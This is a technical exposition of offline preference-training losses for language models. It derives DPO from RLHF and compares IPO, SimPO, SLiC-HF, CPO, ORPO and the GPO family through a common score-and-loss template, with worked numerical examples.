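# The common form of offline preference losses: DPO, IPO, SimPO, and the reference-free and listwise variants

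## Preference data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the derivation of DPO

Offline preference losses train a language model on a fixed collection of judgements about which responses to a prompt are better, without using a separate model of human preferences or generating new text during training. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later losses, including IPO and SimPO, keep much of DPO's structure but change part of it, so understanding DPO's derivation helps in understanding them.

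### Policies, supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x, it has a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these along a response y gives the probability of the whole response:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of calling the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and writes it as π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Preference losses use the logarithm of a response's probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Each token's term is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one.

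Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token of every demonstration has the same training weight, one. SFT therefore cannot directly use the information that a response is bad. Bad responses lose probability only because good ones gain it. In the next phase, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the trained model should stay close to.

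Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x and two responses, y_w (the winner) and y_l (the loser). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. The comparison set covered 33,000 training prompts, against 13,000 for SFT. The contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so the labels are noisy, and any loss that treats each of them as certain will be wrong fairly often. Most modern DPO training uses preferences from a strong language model rather than from people, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

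### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF turns the comparisons into a number for each response and then trains the policy to score well on that number. The first stage needs an assumption about how judgements arise from numbers, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each response has a reward r(x, y). Then the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

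where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers fit a reward model r_φ, a network that outputs one number per response, by making the observed preferences as probable as possible under this formula. That amounts to minimising

L_R = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by removing its final layer and training it to output a single number. In a test of how well such models generalise, they predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

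This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by hand, shifting the rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance, which in RLHF is only a matter of normalization.

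The second stage trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y now comes from the policy π itself. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty is there because the reward model is trustworthy only for responses like those it learned from. A policy free to roam will find odd responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the outputs varied, where pure reward maximisation could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

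Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the second stage is awkward to run. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the objective has no simple gradient, so developers used a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward.

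### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL term out in full, divide by β and change the sign. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising, for each prompt,

E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β] = E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x):

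Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The quantity to minimise becomes a true KL divergence minus log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, so only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by e (about 2.7) when β = 0.1, but by only about 1.1 when β = 1.

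This formula was known before DPO. It is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, since it depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

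p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of two policies, with no reward model and no intractable sum. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the trainable π_θ and fit it to the preference pairs exactly as one would fit a reward model:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])].

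Let ρ be the log-ratio gap, log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]. The DPO loss is then −E[log σ(βρ)]. This is the reward-model loss with the separate network's output replaced by β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which is called the implicit reward, or score.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every response positive probability, any reward function can be written in the form β log(π/π_ref) after adding a term that depends only on the prompt. Exactly one such term works, the one that makes Z(x) equal one.

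The loss needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference. The reference never changes, so its log-probabilities can be cached before training. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this cuts peak memory by half.

### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss shows how a training step moves the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

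∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))].

Training steps move against the gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, with equal weight. The sigmoid in front scales both changes by the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong ordering. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Once the model orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect, while a pair it orders wrongly by a wide margin has a weight near one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

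"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also tests whether the loss optimises the intended objective in practice. In the experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so that both reward and KL divergence from the reference model could be measured. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at a given KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The setting is small and clean, but it is the right test of the derivation because both methods are supposed to optimise the same objective.

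### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that one number per response can account for all the preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so judges should prefer A to C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no assignment of rewards fits, even though the ordering A, B, C is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a reward representation exists exactly when the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for every three responses. Circular preferences also violate this condition. A bigger model does not help, because no rewards can represent such preferences. IPO is designed to avoid this assumption.

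The derivation also assumes that π can be any distribution and that training finds the best one. A real network can represent only some distributions, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines the first problem. When the policy class is restricted, minimising the DPO loss picks the expressible reward function nearest to the true one, where the measure of distance depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The result can reverse some preferences or lower the average reward, even with unlimited clean data from a Bradley–Terry judge. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in large networks.

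Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim to have found another hidden assumption, that the optimal RLHF policy must make the better response more likely than the worse one. They are right that the DPO loss can fall while the worse response remains more likely. Suppose the reference makes the worse response, y_l, 100 times as likely as the better one, y_w, the reward of y_w is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of y_w by e², about 7.4, which still leaves y_l about 13.5 times as likely. But the step that replaces rewards with log-ratios holds whichever response is more likely, and the policy in this example is the RLHF optimum, as Yang and colleagues accept, so the example does not show that DPO and RLHF differ. A low DPO loss means only that the model has raised the probability of the better response relative to the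 worse one, compared with the reference. If the reference favors the worse response strongly enough, that response can remain more likely.

The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, whereas the RLHF objective concerns every response the policy might write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proves that at the optimum the model reproduces the true preference probabilities on the pairs it trained on, but that matching them everywhere takes infinite data covering every response. For responses outside the dataset, the outcome depends on how the network generalises. This can help, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives conditions under which DPO extrapolates from a dataset of mediocre responses to the best ones. But such extrapolation is not reliable, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in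 the worst case, coverage limits how quickly any purely offline method can learn.

### Offline training and the spread of variants

Offline methods train on a dataset that is complete before training begins. Its responses come from some behaviour policy μ, which may be the SFT model, an earlier version of it or a different model. Online methods such as PPO instead sample new responses from the current policy during training. If the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference, so that the reference at least resembles the source of the data.

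Because DPO doesn't require fresh samples, almost anyone could afford to try preference training. Lambert considers this DPO's most important effect. The paper appeared in May 2023, but people took some months to find settings that worked, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-Beta, an open model released that October, then prompted many imitators. Models released in 2025, such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, still used DPO as one stage of their training, although Lambert thinks most laboratories can now get higher peak performance with other methods.

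Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, both because it takes little compute to experiment with and because the assumptions above left room for changes. *InSPO* (2025) describes several: IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from unpaired responses, and R-DPO adds a penalty on length. SimPO removes the reference policy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) counts more than 20 DPO variants that modify the loss function, and many of them differ from the original by a single line of code.

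## The common form: a loss function applied to a difference of scores

The DPO loss has two parts, and a designer can change either one without touching the other. One is the score, log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)], and the other is the logistic function, −log σ, applied to the scaled difference between two scores. Most later losses keep this arrangement and replace one part or the other, and some add a margin or a fine-tuning term. Leaving out the prompt x for brevity, they have the form

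L = E[f(β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] − γ)] + λ · L_SFT.

Here s is the score before scaling by β, f is the loss function, and γ is the margin by which the better response's scaled score should exceed the worse one's. L_SFT is a supervised fine-tuning loss, usually −log π_θ(y_w), with weight λ. Let z be the argument of f. A large positive z means that the model ranks the pair correctly and exceeds the margin by a lot, while a negative z means that it ranks the pair wrongly or falls short of the margin.

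The gradient of the first term, for one pair, is β f′(z)[∇s(y_w) − ∇s(y_l)]. The loss function therefore affects only how much weight a pair gets, while the score determines which way the parameters move. The reference policy is frozen, so log π_θ(y) and log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] have the same gradient, and the reference policy too affects only the weight. Dividing a score by the response's length changes the direction, because it gives the two responses different multipliers.

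### The main losses in one table

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the losses of nine methods, and the table below rearranges most of them to match the template. In the table, n(y) is the number of tokens in y, and p(y) = π_θ(y)^(1/n(y)) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. SLiC-HF stands for Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, CPO for Contrastive Preference Optimization and ORPO for Odds Ratio Preference Optimization.

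| Loss | Score s(y) | Loss function f(z) | Margin γ | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] | logistic, −log σ(z) | 0 | none |
| IPO | log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] | squared, z² | 1 | none |
| SLiC-HF | log π_θ(y), with β = 1 | hinge, max(0, −z) | δ > 0 | −λ log π_θ(y_ref) |
| R-DPO | log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] + (α/β) n(y) | logistic | 0 | none |
| CPO | log π_θ(y) | logistic | 0 | −λ log π_θ(y_w) |
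| SimPO | log π_θ(y) / n(y) | logistic | γ > 0 | none |
| ORPO | log[p(y)/(1 − p(y))], with β = 1 | logistic, weighted by λ | 0 | −log p(y_w) |
| KTO | log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] | does not fit: compares each response with a common threshold | – | none |
| SPPO | log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] | does not fit: sets a separate squared target for each response | – | none |

Some methods are closely related despite their different names. CPO's preference term is the same as SLiC-HF's, except that it uses a logistic function instead of a hinge and has no margin. RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, had already used SimPO's score, the average log-probability per token, and combined it with a zero-margin hinge and an SFT term.

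The sign of R-DPO's length term differs between published tables. Meng and colleagues add α[n(y_w) − n(y_l)] inside the logistic function, while Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) subtract it in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. If the RLHF objective subtracts a penalty of α per token, the optimal policy has r(y) − αn(y) in its exponent where DPO has r(y). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + αn(y), plus a term that cancels when the two rewards are subtracted, so the plus sign is correct. Length then accounts for part of a longer winner's advantage, and training pushes its probability up less.

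The boundary between score and margin is partly a matter of bookkeeping. DPO's z equals

β[log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l)] − β[log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)],

and the second bracket never changes during training. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, therefore treat DPO as a loss on plain log-probabilities with a different margin for each pair. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, go the other way and interpret SimPO's constant margin as an imaginary reference policy that favors every winner by the same amount. In support, they report that adding a constant margin to DPO, which already has a reference, made performance fall steadily as the margin grew. They also point out that ORPO's preference term is approximately a DPO loss with averaged log-probabilities and no reference, so ORPO had used length normalization before SimPO did.

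KTO and SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) fall outside the template because they penalise each response separately. SPPO pulls the winner's log-ratio towards a fixed positive number and the loser's towards a negative one. Yuan and colleagues use a wider form, m(h_w(log π_θ(y_w)) − h_l(log π_θ(y_l))), which covers both methods because it allows different transformations for winner and loser. But when m is the identity, this form is only a sum of two unrelated terms. The narrower template is more informative because, under it, adding the same constant to both scores cannot change the preference term.

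### One pair under different scores

Suppose the better response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30 under the policy, against −32 under the reference. The worse response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −18 under the policy, against −17 under the reference. Training has raised the better response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the worse one's by 1, so the log-ratio gap ρ is 3. With β = 0.1, DPO's z is 0.3 and its loss is log(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.554, down from the 0.693 at which every pair started.

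CPO uses the plain log-probabilities, whose difference is −30 + 18 = −12. At the same β, z is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46. CPO scores the winner well below the loser, largely because the winner is twice as long and each additional token lowers its log-probability.

SimPO averages over tokens, which gives −1.5 for the winner and −1.8 for the loser. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, z is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the loss is 0.91. The order is right, but the scaled gap of 0.6 is smaller than the margin. The same pair is mildly good, bad or nearly good enough, depending on the score. A good β for one method is also no guide to a good β for another, because averaging over tokens shrinks the scores by a factor of 10 or 20 here and by hundreds in a long answer.

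### SLiC-HF and the hinge loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published a loss of this form in the same month as the DPO paper, without deriving it from the RLHF objective. An earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration, had trained a model to give more probability to whichever of two sampled outputs was closer to a reference text. SLiC-HF replaces closeness with human preference:

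max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w) + log π_θ(y_l)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref).

The first term is a hinge loss. It decreases linearly until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ and is zero beyond that, so a pair past the margin contributes no gradient to this term, whereas the logistic loss always leaves a small gradient. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a target y_ref, which can be a human demonstration or the best of several samples from the model. It keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring a second copy of the weights in memory.

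The experiments used a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A separate ranking model compared the outputs with human-written summaries. The SFT model won 45.0% of these comparisons. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised this to 51.7%, and SLiC-HF, trained directly on the human preference data, reached 82.9%. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

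The 82.9% probably overstates the method's performance. Summaries grew from about 24 words to 41, their length did not stabilize during training, and the same ranking model was used to select the checkpoint and evaluate the results. Human raters still supported the general finding. On 100 examples, they chose the summary from a version of SLiC-HF trained on the model's own ranked samples as the best of four 73% of the time.

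Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, noticed that DPO is a logistic regression on preference pairs and that SLiC is almost a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. To complete the parallel, they added the reference policy to SLiC's hinge loss, which gives max(0, 1 − βρ). This equals β · max(0, 1/β − ρ), so the margin on the unscaled gap is δ = 1/β. They also dropped the fine-tuning term because it did not significantly improve their results.

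The name SLiC now covers two losses, one with a reference policy and the original without one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the name for the version with a reference policy and credits Liu and colleagues with adding it. Meng and colleagues compare SimPO with the original. On the worked pair at β = 0.1, the reference-based hinge loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The original loss with δ = 1 is 1 + 12 = 13, excluding its fine-tuning term.

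### Reward learning as binary classification

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extended the parallel to a whole family of losses, which they call GPO. They begin with the reward model and treat its training as a yes-or-no classification problem. Take two responses y₁ and y₂, and let the label be +1 if the judge prefers y₁ and −1 otherwise. The classifier's output is r(y₁) − r(y₂), and its sign is the prediction. The natural measure of failure is the share of wrong signs, but this measure is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The usual remedy in classification is to apply a smoother function f to the product of label and output. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the output, so the product is always the winner's reward minus the loser's, and the loss becomes

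E[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))].

Replacing the reward difference with βρ, as in the derivation of DPO, gives E[f(βρ)]. Using any classification loss as f therefore gives a preference loss. The logistic function gives DPO, the hinge function gives the reference-based SLiC, and the squared function gives IPO. Three other losses from the classification literature had no counterpart among preference methods when Tang and colleagues wrote.

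Not every f will do. Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, meaning that f slopes downwards at zero. Since ρ is zero for every pair when training starts from the reference policy, this slope decides whether the first step favors the winner or the loser. The condition also matters at the end of training. Suppose a share q of judges prefers y₁ to y₂. The expected loss at output z is then

q f(z) + (1 − q) f(−z),

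and its slope at z = 0 is (2q − 1) f′(0). If most judges prefer y₁, this is negative, so for a convex f the minimum lies at a positive z. The classifier agrees with the majority, a property known as Bayes consistency. The argument assumes that the output for each pair can vary freely. When it must be a difference between two rewards, circular preferences can still force some signs to be wrong.

The six functions agree on the sign but can differ greatly in size. The table lists them with the margin written into f, following Tang and colleagues. The fourth column gives the loss on the worked pair, where z = 0.3, and the last column gives the z that minimises the expected loss when 75% of judges prefer the first response.

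| Function | f(z) | Preference method | Loss at z = 0.3 | Best z at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.554 | 1.10 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC, with reference | 0.7 | 1 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none before GPO | 0.741 | 0.55 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none before GPO | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none before GPO | 0.181 | 1.10 |

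The logistic and Savage functions recover the log-odds of the preference, here log 3. The squared function recovers 2q − 1, which cannot exceed 1. The hinge function gives 1 for any majority short of unanimity, so it discards the strength of the preference. Of the six functions, only the squared one rises again past z = 1. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the worked pair would have z = 3. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses would then be zero and the logistic loss about 0.05, but the squared loss would be 4, and training would reduce z. These differences at large z affect how strongly each loss holds the policy near the reference.

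The new functions differ most in how they treat pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. The exponential function, which comes from the AdaBoost algorithm, gives such pairs a weight that grows without limit. The Savage function never exceeds 1, and its slope approaches zero for these pairs, so a mislabelled pair has only a limited effect. This is useful for preference data because labellers often disagree. Tang and colleagues present GPO as a family of convex functions and include Savage among them, but Savage is concave for z below −log 2, about −0.69. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole line must be constant, so Savage could not limit the effect of bad labels in this way if it were convex.

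### What the equivalence theorem covers

Tang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that DPO's link with RLHF holds for the whole family. For any f in the family, minimising E[f(βρ)] directly gives the same policy as first finding the reward function r that minimises E[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))] and then finding the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. The proof uses the change of variables from DPO's derivation.

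The theorem describes only global minimisers, not the path that gradient descent takes or the point at which a developer stops it. Tang and colleagues construct a small example in which gradient descent on an offline penalty need not bring the policy closer to the reference in KL divergence. A minimiser may also not exist. If each pair has a single label, no labels conflict and the policy is flexible enough, then raising every winner's score further above the loser's always lowers the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, so none of them reaches a minimum.

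The choice of f still matters under the theorem, because each function leads to its own reward, as the last column of the table shows, and hence to its own policy. The theorem also depends on the log-ratio score, so it gives no matching RLHF problem for SimPO's or ORPO's score. The framework still assigns one reward to each response, so it has the same difficulty as DPO with circular preferences.

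### Two notations for the squared loss

GPO's squared loss is (βρ − 1)², and the IPO paper's is (ρ − 1/(2τ))². The first equals β²(ρ − 1/β)², so when β = 2τ, both losses have the same target for ρ, and GPO's is β² times IPO's. At β = 0.1, or τ = 0.05, the target is 10. The worked pair, with its gap of 3, then has a loss of 0.49 in GPO's notation and 49 in IPO's. The factor does not move the minimum, but it can affect training if a developer clips large gradients or adds a fine-tuning term.

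Yuan and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, write IPO's target gap as 1/(2β), so their β is the same parameter as τ, and β = 0.1 gives a target gap of 5. The surest way to compare IPO settings is to calculate the target gap for each.

A software implementation can also change the score. Yuan and colleagues note that the TRL library, a common tool for preference training, divides IPO's log-probabilities by the number of tokens, and that the researchers who introduced IPO later reported better results with this averaging. For the worked pair, averaging reduces the gap from 3 to 2/20 + 1/10 = 0.2. Results reported for IPO may therefore come from a loss that is not in the original paper.

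Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the template E[f(βρ)] "ΨPO". This name can also mislead, because Ψ in the IPO paper is a different function from f. It transforms preference probabilities before any loss is defined.

### Which scores and loss functions are legitimate

GPO keeps the log-ratio score and varies the loss function f. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the score, the loss function and the model of human choice together, and shows which combinations preserve the steps of DPO's derivation.

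The score comes from the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. Zhou and colleagues require that the policy from one round of training be the best starting point for the next, whatever the next round's rewards. This leads them to the Bregman divergences, a class of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. Each one starts from a convex function φ and measures how far φ at the new policy lies above its tangent at the reference. For a policy that gives every response some probability, the optimum satisfies

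r(y) = G_y(π) − G_y(π_ref) + c,

where G_y is the derivative of φ with respect to the probability of y, and c is the same for all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in a difference of rewards, as β log Z(x) did for DPO. So a legitimate score is G_y(π_θ) − G_y(π_ref). Choosing φ = Σ π log π gives the KL divergence and the log-ratio score, and Zhou and colleagues connect ORPO's log-odds with another choice of φ.

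Legitimacy in this sense is a weak test. The choice φ = Σ π² also passes, and its score is 2[π_θ(y) − π_ref(y)]. But a response with a log-probability of −30 has a probability of about 10^(−13), so this score would give a language model almost no gradient.

For human choice, Zhou and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with

p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = F(u(y₁) − u(y₂)),

where u is a utility, F is any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and F(z) + F(−z) is at most 1. Bradley–Terry is the case in which F is the sigmoid and the sum is exactly 1. If the sum is smaller, the remainder is the chance that the judge declines to choose. A non-negative margin then has a natural meaning. With F(z) = σ(z − 1), two equally good responses each win 27% of the time, and the judge abstains in the other 46% of cases. This is a tidy justification for SimPO's margin, although a dataset of winners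 and losers contains no abstentions that could test it.

A strictly proper loss penalizes probability forecasts so that the average penalty is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. Zhou and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that for any strictly decreasing f and any F of the kind above, some strictly proper loss gives the penalty f when the forecast is made through F. They conclude that a designer can choose f without committing to Bradley–Terry or any other particular model of choice.

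The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proper loss exists, whereas training uses just f(z) for one ordering of a pair and f(−z) for the other. With the logistic function, the best z is the log-odds of the preference whatever F is, and only the sigmoid turns log-odds back into the right probabilities. If judges follow some other F and never abstain, DPO can still be trained, but its scores will not in general be their utilities. Dropping Bradley–Terry also does not remove the need for utilities. No utilities fit the earlier example of judges who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. F would have to equal 0.75 at the A–B utility gap, at the B–C gap and at their sum. Since F is strictly increasing, all three gaps would have to be zero, but F(0) cannot exceed one half.

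The theorem does not require f to be convex, so it also covers functions such as the Savage loss. Zhou and colleagues tested a related loss, an exponential that levels off at a ceiling for badly misranked pairs, on a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. Models trained with this loss won 44.6% of comparisons against models trained with the ordinary exponential loss when the ceiling was 10, 54.5% when it was 6 and 53.0% when it was 3. Another language model judged the comparisons, and the percentages are averages over two runs. In these tests, the non-convex loss trained a model about as well as the convex one, and the differences are too small to favor either.

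The theorem requires f to decrease everywhere. Read strictly, this excludes the hinge loss, which is flat beyond its margin, although strictly decreasing functions can approximate it as closely as desired. IPO's squared loss is a more serious exception, because it rises again once the gap passes its target. Zhou and colleagues' table of DPO variants includes only a modified version that stays at zero beyond the target. IPO has a separate derivation that starts from preference probabilities instead of utilities, and the rise beyond the target is deliberate, so the exclusion does not show that the squared loss is faulty.

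## The ΨPO paradigm and IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The paper first appeared online in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, and much of it explains how DPO can go wrong.

### Two approximations in RLHF

In the ΨPO analysis, RLHF depends on two approximations. The first is that pointwise rewards can replace pairwise preferences, so that a single number for each response stands in for the probabilities that one response beats another. The second is that a reward model fitted to a dataset will also correctly score the new responses that the policy generates during training. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first because its derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model.

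The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the policy must now generalise beyond the dataset, as the reward model had to before.

### The ΨPO objective

Let p*(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, again leaving out the prompt. Azar and colleagues propose to maximise a function of this probability directly:

E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π and y′ from the behaviour policy μ. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) can be any non-decreasing function of a probability, and τ plays the part of DPO's β. They call this Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. It contains no reward, and the preferences may be circular.

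Averaging over the opponents y′ gives each response one number:

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))].

The objective is then the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward, so the same derivation as before gives the best policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". A pointwise number has come back, but it now has a definition, as average success against responses from μ. Nobody has to assume that it explains every pairwise preference.

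Proposition 1 of the paper recovers the older methods. Take Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. If Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and therefore

g(y) = r(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[r(y′)].

The last term is the same for every y, so it cancels in the rescaling. The best ΨPO policy is therefore also the best policy for RLHF with reward r and for DPO.

In this case Ψ inverts the sigmoid, turning a preference probability back into a difference in rewards. *MallowsPO* (2024) models people as agreeing more about some prompts than others, and shows that no single Ψ fits this model. Its objective requires a Ψ that varies with the prompt, such as the log-odds multiplied by a prompt-specific factor.

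DPO and RLHF also agree when the real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. According to Proposition 4, if some reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the best policy for that reward is also the best DPO policy. To prove this, let π_r be the best policy for a reward r. Substituting the formula for π_r shows that its DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of r. Every policy π with the same support as the reference is also the best policy for some reward, τ log(π/π_ref). If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, its reward would have a lower reward-model loss than the minimiser, which is impossible. This is the logistic case of the theorem that Tang and colleagues later proved for all of GPO.

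When preferences are circular, DPO and RLHF approximate them with the same error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry preferences closest to the real ones in KL divergence. Their result can differ from that of ΨPO with the log-odds as Ψ, which averages the true log-odds and fits no model.

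### Why certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

The log-odds function has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by about 0.4, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. Azar and colleagues doubt that anyone wants to reward those two improvements equally.

The problem is worst when every judge prefers y to y′, so that p*(y ≻ y′) = 1. Bradley–Terry can produce this probability only if r(y) − r(y′) is infinite, and the optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero for every value of τ. If y and y′ are the only responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, moving all the probability onto y raises the KL penalty by τ log 2. This increase is finite for every τ, so the infinite gain in reward always outweighs it.

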